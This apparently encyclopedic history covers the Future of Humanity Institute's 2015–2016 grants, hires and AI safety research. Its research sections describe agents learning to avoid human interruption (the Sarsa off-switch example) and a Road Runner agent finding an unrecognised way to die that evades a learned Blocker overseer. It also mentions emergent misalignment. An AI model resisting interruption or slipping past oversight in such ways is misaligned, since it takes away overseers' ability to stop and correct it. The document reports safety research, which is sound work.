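# The Future of Humanity Institute's hiring in AI safety and AI strategy, 2015 to 2016

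## The institute in 2015 and the money for new posts

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied humanity's long-term prospects and the dangers that might cut them short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, though its staff also came from computer science, mathematics and economics. Its first funding came from James Martin, a writer on technology, through the university's interdisciplinary Oxford Martin School, which is named after him.

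FHI was small and short of funds for most of its first decade. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides the director, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its longest-serving members. The researchers felt pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work, sometimes on less relevant topics because these brought in money. Outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels, which also limited whom FHI could hire.

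The institute had little to spend. Sandberg's totals add up to a little over £4m in eleven years, or less than £400,000 a year. The Martin School gave £1.3m between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2m for 2012 to 2014, to which a private donor added £225,000. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9m between 2013 and 2016, and private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016.

### AI at FHI before the new grants

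FHI's members had worried about artificial intelligence from the start, but AI became a main line of research only around 2011. Two years earlier, Bostrom had begun a book on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). While Bostrom was writing it, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on AI safety.

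The book is mainly about what Bostrom called the control problem, which is how to keep an AI that is more capable than people under their control, or at least in line with their aims. Two claims make the problem look hard. The first is that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable system need not have decent goals. The second is that systems with many different goals would have similar reasons to do certain things, such as gather resources or avoid being switched off. If both are right, a system could do great harm even if nobody designed it to, and its makers would have to build in safeguards deliberately.

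Work on that design question is technical AI safety. The *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* describes it as research into computer science techniques for building safer systems. FHI used the term "AI strategy" for research into how geopolitics, forms of government and long-term trends will affect the development of advanced AI, and what states and companies should do about it. People now usually call this AI governance. FHI came to want both kinds of work because, as Sandberg explains, a technical solution might not be enough. Somebody would still have to adopt it, perhaps while racing a competitor who had not.

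### A book and a conference

*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates endorsed it. Then, in January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young non-profit in Boston, brought AI researchers to Puerto Rico for a conference on the future of the technology, where Bostrom gave a talk. The Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) reported that Dewey was a principal author of the research agenda FLI published afterwards, which he drafted with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. FLI also released an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and Musk announced that he would give $10m for such research.

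It is hard to tell how much of FHI's growth came from the book and how much from the conference. Sandberg and the university's press office both link the growth to the book, and both had reason to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a separate Californian non-profit that also worked on AI safety, credited both in its *2015 in review* (2016). The conference seems to have mattered most for people who were not already persuaded. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose staff attended, wrote in *Future of Life Institute General Support* that the conference seemed to lead many prominent newcomers to take the issue more seriously. Musk said he donated because of the AI researchers' support for the letter. It is plausible that the conference produced the fund and that the book made FHI the obvious applicant for it.

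### The Future of Life Institute awards

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered the first part of Musk's money in an open competition in the first half of 2015. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won, sharing about $7m, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The largest award, $1.5m (about £1m), went to Bostrom for what became the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC), a joint venture of FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. It was the only award for a research centre. The university's announcement did not give each partner's share.

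In the Future of Life Institute's project summary, *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the applicants proposed to develop policies that governments, industry leaders and others could enact to reduce the long-term risks of AI. They argued that with nuclear fission, policy had often come after the technology, and that safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put in place. The summary is entirely about policy, but Oxford's press office described the grant as paying for "policy and technical research", and FHI used it for both.

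Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy both funded the grants, though accounts of this period often call them "Musk-funded". The headline of the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) mentions only Musk, but the text names both funders. Musk's contribution to the round was capped at $6m. Open Philanthropy judged that good proposals would go unfunded at that level and added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total. It did not publish a list of the projects its share paid for, so Musk's share of SAIRC's funding is unknown.

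FLI had to pay out Musk's part of the money evenly, at $2m a year for three years, which favoured projects that could spread their costs. Overheads, the share a university takes for its buildings and administration, could not exceed 15%, which would leave SAIRC roughly $1.3m for the work itself. Grantees had to report their progress every year. FLI planned to support the teams for up to three years, with most starting by September 2015, so SAIRC was temporary from the beginning.

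The field was small enough for an employee of FHI, the biggest winner, to help run this competition. Dewey was still working at FHI in April 2015, and Open Philanthropy later described him as "highly involved" in helping FLI administer the round. A review panel that met in late June made the final decisions.

A second award, of $227,212, went to Owain Evans, a researcher at FHI, for a project on how an AI could learn what people value by watching their choices, even though people procrastinate and plan badly. The Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values* gives the amount. The grant was for technical safety in the strict sense and was separate from SAIRC.

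Sandberg writes that FHI researchers received $1.8m in this round. The SAIRC and Evans grants add up to only $1,727,212. The difference is probably Owen Cotton-Barratt's award of $119,670. He did research for FHI but held the award through the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity with close ties to FHI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, he was to model how the field should divide its effort between near and distant problems. His award brings the total to $1,846,882, which is consistent with Sandberg's figure. So $1.8m fairly represents what people connected with FHI won, but it overstates what FHI could spend, because one award went through another organisation and Cambridge had a share of the largest.

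### The other money

FHI's biggest award of 2015 was a €2m Advanced Grant, which the European Research Council gave Bostrom in August for a project called UnPrEDICT. The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) announced the grant. The project challenged the precautionary principle, the rule that society should hold back from a possibly catastrophic technology until science has settled the doubts. Bostrom objected that the research needed to settle them can itself be dangerous, as with experiments that make viruses more transmissible. The principle also takes no account of moral uncertainty, for instance about what people owe to future generations. The team was to work out better rules and try them on three cases, only one of which was AI: geoengineering, biotechnology with both civil and military uses, and "automation and machine intelligence".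 CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists the grant under the council's 2014 call, which means that the Puerto Rico conference did not prompt the bid.

The money from Alexander Tamas, a technology investor, was older. FHI advertised a three-year fellowship in his name in January 2012, in a notice headed *Oxford - Postdoc Research Fellowship* that Sandberg (2012) passed on to a mailing list. The holder was to study the long-term future of machine intelligence, its risks and its foundations, without building any AI applications. Dewey held this fellowship at the start of 2015. By the end of 2016 both Armstrong and Evans were fellows of an Alexander Tamas Initiative, so a private donor was supporting the core of FHI's technical work alongside the better-known grants. Sandberg gives no separate figure for Tamas's gift, which may be part of the £760,000 he reports from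 private individuals.

Amlin's £0.9m funded work on insurance rather than AI. The company wanted to know whether insurers were creating a shared weakness by all relying on the same few catastrophe models, and the collaboration produced a scoring system for that risk in 2015. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to another Oxford institute.

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave £10m for a ten-year Centre for the Future of Intelligence, led by Cambridge with branches at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Bostrom said the money would let FHI "significantly further scale up" its research. But Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, expected about ten postdoctoral posts across all the sites, with research positions most likely to begin in April 2017. FHI had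 only part of the grant, and its hiring in 2015 and 2016 did not depend on it.

Donors made further pledges in 2016, mostly for purposes other than AI. Luke Ding offered to pay William MacAskill's full salary for five years, and Hilary Greaves's for four years if she could not find other funding. The two philosophers were to set up an institute for effective altruism, the study of how to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy gave $115,652 towards hiring a biosecurity specialist, according to the Timelines Wiki. FHI put its new pledges for the year at £1.4m.

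Some of the new grants only replaced funding that was ending, so counting them all as additions to a stable budget would exaggerate the growth. The Oxford Martin School had funded FHI since 2005, but its support ran only until 2015 (Oxford Martin School, *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*, 2018), and Amlin's contract was in its last years.

### From grants to posts

FHI began recruiting before it won the FLI money. On 15 April 2015 Dewey told a mailing list about a two-year fellowship in AI safety, paying £30,434 to £37,394 a year. He added in *Research position on AI at Future of Humanity Institute* (Dewey, 2015) that FHI hoped for more funding for similar jobs. The pay was close to that of the 2012 Tamas fellowship, but the term was a year shorter.

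In the larger round, FHI sought four postdoctoral researchers. FLI published the call on 8 December, and applications were due by 6 January 2016. SAIRC was to employ three of the researchers, and the European grant was to fund the fourth. The requirements below come from Dewey's message and Conn's *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (2015).

| Post | Funding | What applicants needed | Person appointed |
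|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety (April 2015) | Not stated | A good first degree in mathematics, computer science, statistics or similar; doctorate and machine learning desirable only | Not named |
| AI (December 2015) | SAIRC | A technical background, knowledge of current machine learning and of the people working on it, and the skill to improve on proposed solutions to the control problem | Jan Leike |
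| AI policy (December 2015) | SAIRC | The ability to assess social and strategic effects of new technology and weigh policy responses; perhaps economics, political science or risk analysis | Miles Brundage |
| AI strategy (December 2015) | SAIRC | Outstanding analytical ability in any relevant discipline, to judge technologies that do not yet exist but could affect AI | Not named |
| UnPrEDICT (December 2015) | European Research Council | A strong generalist, to work on decisions about existential risk when the facts and the models are both uncertain | Not named |

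FHI was evidently willing to train people. It encouraged strong mathematicians and machine learning researchers to apply for the technical SAIRC post even if they had never worked on safety, provided they would switch to it. The April post did not require a doctorate. This openness makes sense for a field with so few specialists.

The table matches two names to posts by job title. In its summer update, the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) announced Leike as Machine Learning Research Fellow and Brundage as Policy Research Fellow, both within SAIRC. These titles correspond to the first two posts of December. None of the people FHI said it had hired in 2016 had a title that matched the strategy post or the UnPrEDICT post. FHI may have left those two posts empty, filled them later or given the work to existing staff.

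### The institute at the end of 2016

FHI reported in its *Annual Review 2016* that it grew by a third that year, to around 24 people, which implies about 18 at the start of the year and a net gain of six. The total overstates the number of full-time researchers, because it includes support staff and research associates, who usually had their main jobs elsewhere.

Seven people joined. Leike and Brundage came to do research on AI, and Carrick Flynn, a project manager, was soon helping to organise the strategy work. Piers Millett, a former United Nations official, came to work on biotechnology, MacAskill and Greaves came to work on effective altruism, and Kathryn Mecrow became administrative officer. Feng Zhou, Cecilia Tilli and Ben Levinstein left. Leike also moved to DeepMind, Google's AI company, within the year, but he stayed on as an associate, so the count may still include him. FHI also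 had interns, a visiting researcher and an outside consultant, some of whom worked on AI safety, but they were temporary.

FHI gained two research fellows in AI during its year of growth, and one of them had left its payroll by the end of that year. It made other gains too, but fewer than half of the new arrivals worked on AI.

In July 2015, Oxford's press office said that the SAIRC grant would allow FHI to become "the world's largest research institute" working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) said on 4 December that FHI already "is" the largest, four days before the call for the new researchers appeared. Neither announcement gave a headcount for FHI or any other institute.

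The claim could well have been true, but mainly because there was so little competition. CSER had one researcher in September 2015 and eight by the following August (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2016). MIRI was large enough to send ten people to a workshop at FHI in May 2016, but it specialised in technical work. FHI, with 24 people and both technical and policy research, could lead such a field, though its lead is much less certain if its specialists in biotechnology and ethics are left out and only the people who worked on AI are counted.

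This estimate of what the SAIRC grant could buy is rough and is not FHI's own. FHI expected to spend about £1.3m in 2017. Divided among 24 people, that is some £54,000 each, which looks reasonable for fellows earning £30,000 to £37,000 before employer's costs, offices and travel. At that rate, £1m pays for about 18 person-years. The true number is probably lower, because associates who drew no salary lower the average. Three fellows at Oxford for three years would have used nine of those person-years, leaving at most nine for Cambridge, the workshops and everyone else.

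## The technical safety researchers and their work

Stuart Armstrong, Owain Evans and Jan Leike wrote most of FHI's technical safety papers in 2015 and 2016. Armstrong had been there longest. Evans and Leike each brought a line of research he had begun elsewhere.

Evans studied philosophy and mathematics at Columbia, then spent seven years on a philosophy doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of his two supervisors worked on machine learning, and by 2010 Evans was publishing on how to infer people's preferences.

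Owain Evans's postdoctoral job at FHI began in 2015, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. Sandberg reproduces a photograph of him at an FHI seminar in May 2012, with Bostrom and the physicist David Deutsch, but Evans was still a student at MIT then. In September 2016 Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, gave his title as "FHI-Amlin Postdoctoral Research Fellow". This suggests that money from the insurer Amlin, meant for research on catastrophe models, paid for his post at first. His FLI grant of about $227,000 therefore seems to have supported a researcher FHI already had, though the CV doesn't give the month he started, so the grant may have come first.

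Leike studied mathematics and computer science in Freiburg and worked on software verification before turning to AI. He then did a doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, who had devised a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. FHI hired him in 2016 for its machine learning post at SAIRC. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that he chose FHI because he expected to keep doing theory, and that he stayed for about six months.

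Nearly all of their work concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. By trial and error, it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward over time. The agent doesn't need to be shown the right behaviour, but someone has to supply the reward, and the agent will pursue whatever the reward measures, even where that differs from what its designers wanted.

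### Inferring values from imperfect choices

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to infer people's preferences from their choices, so that designers don't have to write a reward by hand. The usual version assumes that people choose the best option apart from random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) objected in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that human errors are systematic. Their example is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

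Their model starts with a standard choice rule, in which the probability that a person takes action a is proportional to exp(α × EU(a)). EU(a) is the action's expected utility, including what follows from it. The number α measures how reliably the person picks the best action. When α is zero the choice is random, and when it is large the person almost always picks the best action.

Evans and his co-authors added two human weaknesses to this rule. People can have false beliefs, for example that a closed restaurant is open. They can also discount the future hyperbolically, so a benefit d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience.

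Hyperbolic discounting makes people change their minds. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $100 in 30 days counts for $3.23 and $110 in 31 days for $3.44, so the same person would rather wait the extra day. When the thirtieth day comes, they take the $100.

A naive planner assumes that their later self will weigh things as they do now, while a sophisticated planner expects this change of mind and plans around it. The paper's test environment is a small grid of streets, where the shortest way to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop. A naive planner who likes the café best takes this route and gives in at the shop, but a sophisticated planner with the same tastes takes a longer route to avoid the temptation.

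An example with invented numbers shows how the standard method goes wrong. A naive planner values the café at 10 and a donut at 5, with k and α both equal to 1. The café is six steps away and the donut shop is four. At the start, the café's discounted value is 10/7, or 1.43, and the donut's is 5/5, or 1, so she sets out for the café. When she reaches the door of the donut shop, the donut has its full value of 5, while the café, still two steps away, has a discounted value of 10/3, or 3.33, so she will probably eat the donut.

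Suppose a model assumes rational choice and initially gives equal probability to her true values and the reverse (10 for the donut, 5 for the café). By the choice rule, a person with her true values would stop for the donut with probability 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.7%, while a person with the reverse values would do so 99.3% of the time. After one donut, the model therefore gives the wrong values a probability of 99.3%. If the model allows for discounting, the probabilities of stopping become 84% and almost 100%, so the donut is weak evidence either way and her route matters more. The paper's grid has a second donut shop closer to the start, and a real donut lover would more likely have gone there.

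Evans and colleagues tested their algorithm using other people's judgments as the correct answers. In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of the walks described above and rated those about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing what the walker knew. These participants and the model agreed on the three most likely kinds of explanation, but both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation.

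The third experiment tested preferences directly. Fifty people saw someone choose the donut chain twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of the 50 human judges, 27 (54%) chose the café, which is nearly an even split and therefore weak support for the algorithm. The first two experiments are better evidence, but for the more modest claim that people explain each other's choices by temptation and ignorance, and that a model without these is incomplete.

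The general problem is still open. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption that people act nearly optimally as a big limitation of inverse reinforcement learning. The paper studies a person who is still learning to act well, and proves that a program can recover the person's preferences under some conditions and cannot under others.

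### Stopping an agent without teaching it to resist

Armstrong's main paper of 2016, written with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, dealt with human intervention. *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator wanted the boxes brought in and intervened only because of the rain.

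The same process could teach an agent to disable its off switch. In Orseau and Armstrong's remedy, the operator temporarily overrides the agent's behaviour without changing its observations, so that the interruption does not look like a feature of the world. The agent also needs a learning rule that ignores the override. They call an agent safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

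Q-learning, a common algorithm, already has this property. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ is the weight on later rewards, and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available there. The formula uses the best next action, whatever the agent really does next. If the operator forces the agent to do something else, the forced action never enters the sum.

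Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next. When the operator forces that action, any resulting loss of reward lowers the estimate for the step before, and the agent learns to avoid situations where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a small example. One course of action earns 1 per step but passes through a state where interruptions happen, and the other earns 0.9 and avoids that state. If each later reward counts half as much as the one before, the first course is worth 2 without interruptions and the second 1.8. Once at least half of the attempted interruptions take effect, the first is worth no more than 1.75, and Sarsa settles for the second. A small change to the algorithm fixes this. During an interruption, it updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

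These proofs rest on strong assumptions. The environment must have a finite number of states, each reachable from all the others, and the agent must keep trying every action in every state for ever. The designers must have specified the reward correctly. The biggest drawback for a safety device is that the interruption cannot always work during training, because an agent that people stopped every time might never explore enough to learn the task. The probability that an interruption works rises to 1 only in the limit. The paper also proves a weaker result for an idealised agent in any deterministic, computable environment, but it leaves open whether the approach extends to algorithms that search for a policy directly.

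In *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016), MIRI, a Californian institute, called the result "a new angle of attack on the problem of corrigibility", the problem of building AI systems that let people correct them. This seems fair, but the result is narrow. The theorems show how to keep interruptions from biasing what an agent learns about its task. They don't seem to cover an agent that could work out from its surroundings that it has an off switch and plan accordingly, which is the case that worried Bostrom in *Superintelligence*.

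### Collaboration with DeepMind and MIRI

The joint paper was part of a regular exchange between FHI and DeepMind, whose researchers met weekly in 2016 and held monthly seminars on technical safety, alternating between Oxford and London. At one seminar, Orseau presented his work on models of agents, and Evans led a discussion of a new paper on preference learning from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The meetings gave FHI, an institute in a philosophy faculty, steady contact with a leading AI company. FHI also counted more than a hundred media articles that mentioned the interruption paper, though such coverage is a better measure of public interest than of scientific influence.

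FHI and MIRI also ran a 22-day colloquium in Berkeley in May and June. More than fifty people from 25 institutions attended, with about fifteen taking part on a typical day. The workshops included two days on how to specify preferences, which was Evans's subject.

### Costly feedback and human overseers

Evans and Leike worked together on *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), a paper about the cost of human feedback that was first presented at a workshop in 2016. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes its reward after every action. In the paper's version, the agent still earns the reward but observes the amount only if it pays a fixed cost, c. This resembles a clinical trial in which doctors can find out how well a treatment worked only by ordering an expensive test.

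The simplest case is a row of slot machines with different average payouts, which the agent plays n times. It tries to minimise the sum of its regret (how far its total winnings fall short of what the best machine would have paid) and a penalty of c for each payout it observes. The best plan is to observe for a while and then stop for good, since information loses value as fewer rounds remain. Deciding when to stop is hard because one more observation rarely changes which machine seems best, so an agent that judges each observation on its own stops too early.

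The problem is harder when each observation has a cost. In the worst case, regret over n rounds grows in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when observation is free. For 10,000 rounds that is roughly 464 against 100, ignoring constants. The paper's rule estimates how many consecutive observations it would take to change the agent's choice, and keeps observing while their total cost is below a set multiple of the expected loss from committing now. In tests with costs of 2 and 50, the rule came close to the best competing algorithm but never beat it, though its performance suffered less when the cost changed. The result was preliminary, and Schulze and Evans later returned to the problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018).

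Evans also ran FHI's internship programme in AI safety and machine learning. The 2016 interns included Daniel Filan, who helped Evans write an online textbook on modelling agents, and David Abel. Evans wrote a paper with Abel on how a human can guide a reinforcement learner, whatever its internal design. The following year, Evans built on the paper in a larger experiment with William Saunders and Girish Sastry, both then at Oxford.

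In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn a task without a single catastrophe. Trial and error alone cannot achieve this, because the agent has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. In their scheme, a person watches the agent, blocks any catastrophic action, substitutes a safe one and penalizes the agent. A second program, the Blocker, learns to imitate the person's decisions and then takes over permanently.

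They tested this on three Atari games, in which they defined certain outcomes as catastrophic. Saunders and Sastry watched the agent for about four and a half hours per game, and the Blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours of play. Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
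| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

The most interesting result is the failure in Road Runner, where the agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames, but then the agent found a new way to die. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for its enemy, a position the Blocker apparently did not recognise as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

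For comparison, they also punished an agent for catastrophes without blocking them, and it never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agent kept forgetting how bad the catastrophes were and had to cause another to relearn it.

The scheme needs a great deal of human time, and the paper is unusually frank that this would keep it from scaling. Saunders and colleagues calculated the time by multiplying the time per label by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. For Pong that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. There were only 166 observations per catastrophe because the untrained agent caused catastrophes so often. Once it had learned to avoid them, the figure rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same training set would take 110 days. For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, they estimated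 at least a year of watching. The 2015 FLI grant helped to pay for both this paper and the one on preferences.

### Leike after FHI

FHI's review of 2016 credits Leike with several results, but two of the most prominent came from his doctorate, as he explained in the Future of Life Institute interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). In one paper, Leike and his co-authors studied a variant of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which no computer could run. They showed that the variant eventually learns to act optimally in a very wide class of environments, and the paper won a best student paper prize at a 2016 conference. The other paper, written with MIRI researchers, described idealised agents that can learn to predict one another. AIXI cannot do this because it assumes a computable world but is not computable itself.

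The remaining papers are the one on costly rewards and a short one on measuring how thoroughly an agent has explored its environment, which is a reasonable output for six months. FHI employed him between his doctorate and his job at DeepMind, but his main theoretical results of that year owed more to his time in Canberra than to his time in Oxford.

Leike left because he had come to think that experiments were more promising than theory and that DeepMind was a better place to run them. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, had begun to work well, but researchers could prove very little about it mathematically.

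At DeepMind, Leike worked with OpenAI on a method for learning a reward from human comparisons. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the agent's reward. The researchers used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is much easier to recognise than to define. But when people stopped giving feedback during training, the agent sometimes started behaving in ways that the network wrongly scored as good. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that he wanted to know when a system should ask for more feedback, which is close to the question he and Evans had studied at FHI.

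Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021. His list of papers includes one from 2022 on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever led a new team at OpenAI. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), an interview by the former FHI intern Daniel Filan, describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research as well as a person, and to use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem within four years. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Jan Leike*.

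Leike's career is linked to FHI mostly by subject. He was already thinking about costly human feedback in Oxford, but he developed the comparison method at a company, with engineers and experimental systems, after giving up the kind of research he had come to FHI to do.

### Evans after the first grant

Evans stayed much longer, becoming a research scientist at FHI in 2017. He and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who had shared his first FLI grant, held a second, worth $225,000, from 2018 to 2021. The new project's abstract, in the Future of Life Institute's *Factored Cognition* (2023), shows a change of view. It lists inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of the first grant, among methods that were arguably unsafe to scale up, because an agent could become misaligned once it had more cognitive resources than its overseer.

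The new proposal was to strengthen the overseer by having a person answer hard questions with help from an earlier version of the AI. The next version would then learn from the answers. This method works only if people can break difficult reasoning into small, mostly independent pieces, so Evans and Stuhlmüller planned to test that with human volunteers standing in for the AI. From 2019 Evans also worked at Ought, a research organisation in San Francisco, where he and Stuhlmüller continued this work with Saunders.

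Evans now runs Truthful AI, a Berkeley non-profit that he founded, according to the *Owain Evans* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. He has mentored more than 30 junior researchers, according to *Owain Evans*, his profile at MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. In *Emergent Misalignment*, which dblp lists as a 2025 conference paper, Jan Betley, Evans and six others found that further training a language model on a narrow task can make it misaligned well beyond that task.

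That result has little to do with donut shops or hyperbolic discounting. Evans's FHI papers of 2015 to 2017 were about small simulated worlds and Atari games, and none of their algorithms leads to it. It is loosely connected to *Trial without Error*, which also studied how a trained system can go wrong in situations its trainers did not prepare for. Evans's practice of doing research with junior people and training them as he went carried over more directly.

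## The strategy and policy researchers and the programme that followed

The strategy researchers had a less specific brief than their technical colleagues. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the SAIRC proposal, the applicants planned to study what would happen once AI systems surpassed people in most fields. They worried about "bad actors", such as irresponsible governments, but also thought the technology could be so capable that it would be dangerous whoever held it. They promised to "formulate, analyze, and test" policies for it.

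Rules for superintelligence were probably untestable in 2016, and SAIRC mostly did more basic work. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists its early projects. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, drafted a history of the atomic bomb as a guide to secrecy and to races between states. Andrew Snyder-Beattie drafted a paper on the strategic importance of warning shots, and Anders Sandberg wrote a research agenda on information hazards, or true information that does harm when it spreads. Ord also presented a model suggesting that rational rivals might have strong reasons to avoid a reckless race. In Sandberg's summary, *Racing to the Precipice*, FHI's earlier and better-known model, had instead suggested that a winner-takes-all contest might push developers towards haste.

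Three people did much of the policy work. Miles Brundage came from Arizona State University, where he studied how societies can steer new technologies. He had already reviewed Bostrom's book in *Futures* (Brundage 2015, *Taking superintelligence seriously*). Oxford employed him from 25 July 2016 to 18 August 2018, according to *AI*, a University of Oxford case study for the UK's 2021 assessment of university research. Carrick Flynn had a law degree from Yale and first came to FHI as a volunteer doing basic office tasks. Allan Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science at Yale and an FHI research associate, so he wasn't one of the 2016 hires. He became the most important of the three for the programme that followed.

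### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom finished *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the main strategy paper of the period, in April 2016, a few months after OpenAI launched with openness as part of its public identity. He asked whether more openness would be good for the world, using the word mainly to mean the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas.

Bostrom thought that openness in AI development would spread its benefits in the near future, because once software exists, supplying it to another user costs almost nothing. Over a longer period, openness could discourage investment, because a company earns less from ideas it has to give away. But companies have other reasons to do open research. It keeps their staff up to date, gives them a head start in using what they invent, and attracts good researchers who want to publish. His best guess was that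 a laboratory that chose to be more open would speed up progress a little, but he could not tell what effect a rule requiring everyone to be more open would have.

Faster progress matters a great deal to anyone who cares mainly about people alive today, because almost 1% of them die each year and advanced AI might save some. It also leaves less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway, so a general increase in openness would help them less than it would help everyone else. Bostrom gave these effects little weight because he expected openness to change the speed of progress only modestly.

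Bostrom's main worry was that openness would make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more teams end up near the front. Suppose that making a finished system safe takes another six months. The leader can do that work and stay ahead only if its lead over the next team is longer than six months, and openness shortens the lead. Safety might also make a system slower. A developer far ahead of its rivals could accept a system that runs at a hundredth of the speed for a while, but one in a close race could not.

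A larger field is also more likely to include a careless team. If each team has an independent 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.9ⁿ for n teams, or 27% for three teams and 88% for twenty. The 10% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why Bostrom thought restraint would be harder to organise among many competitors.

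Openness might also make D smaller. Outsiders could examine the system and help make it safe. Bostrom thought they might be especially useful because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance. Developers who expected to share in a rival's success would also have less reason to rush.

The best objection to Bostrom's argument is that a leader with six months to spare could use them to make its own position permanent instead of working on safety. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of leaving the creation of human-level AI, and the choice of its values, to a few. Elon Musk had defended OpenAI on similar grounds. Bostrom accepted that openness made a takeover by the leader less likely. But he replied that a world with many independent AI powers would have trouble cooperating, which could be fatal if someone invented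 a cheap weapon with no defence against it. On balance, he judged the political effects of a closer race to be bad for humanity's survival. That judgement depends on how far one trusts the likely leader, and Bostrom wrote much more about the dangers of having many powers than about the dangers of having one.

His practical advice was more moderate. He favoured openness about safety techniques and a project's goals, and was wary of sharing code and science near the end of the race. Publishing early gives away little, because the ideas would have spread by then anyway. But a laboratory that reserves the right to stop sharing later cannot credibly promise openness. OpenAI, for example, later stopped publishing the details of its leading models.

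The argument has since moved from code and ideas to weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers proprietary systems that control what people read more dangerous than the misuse of open ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release the weights of advanced models. It recommends deciding case by case, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe. This is close to Bostrom's view that there are different kinds and degrees of openness.

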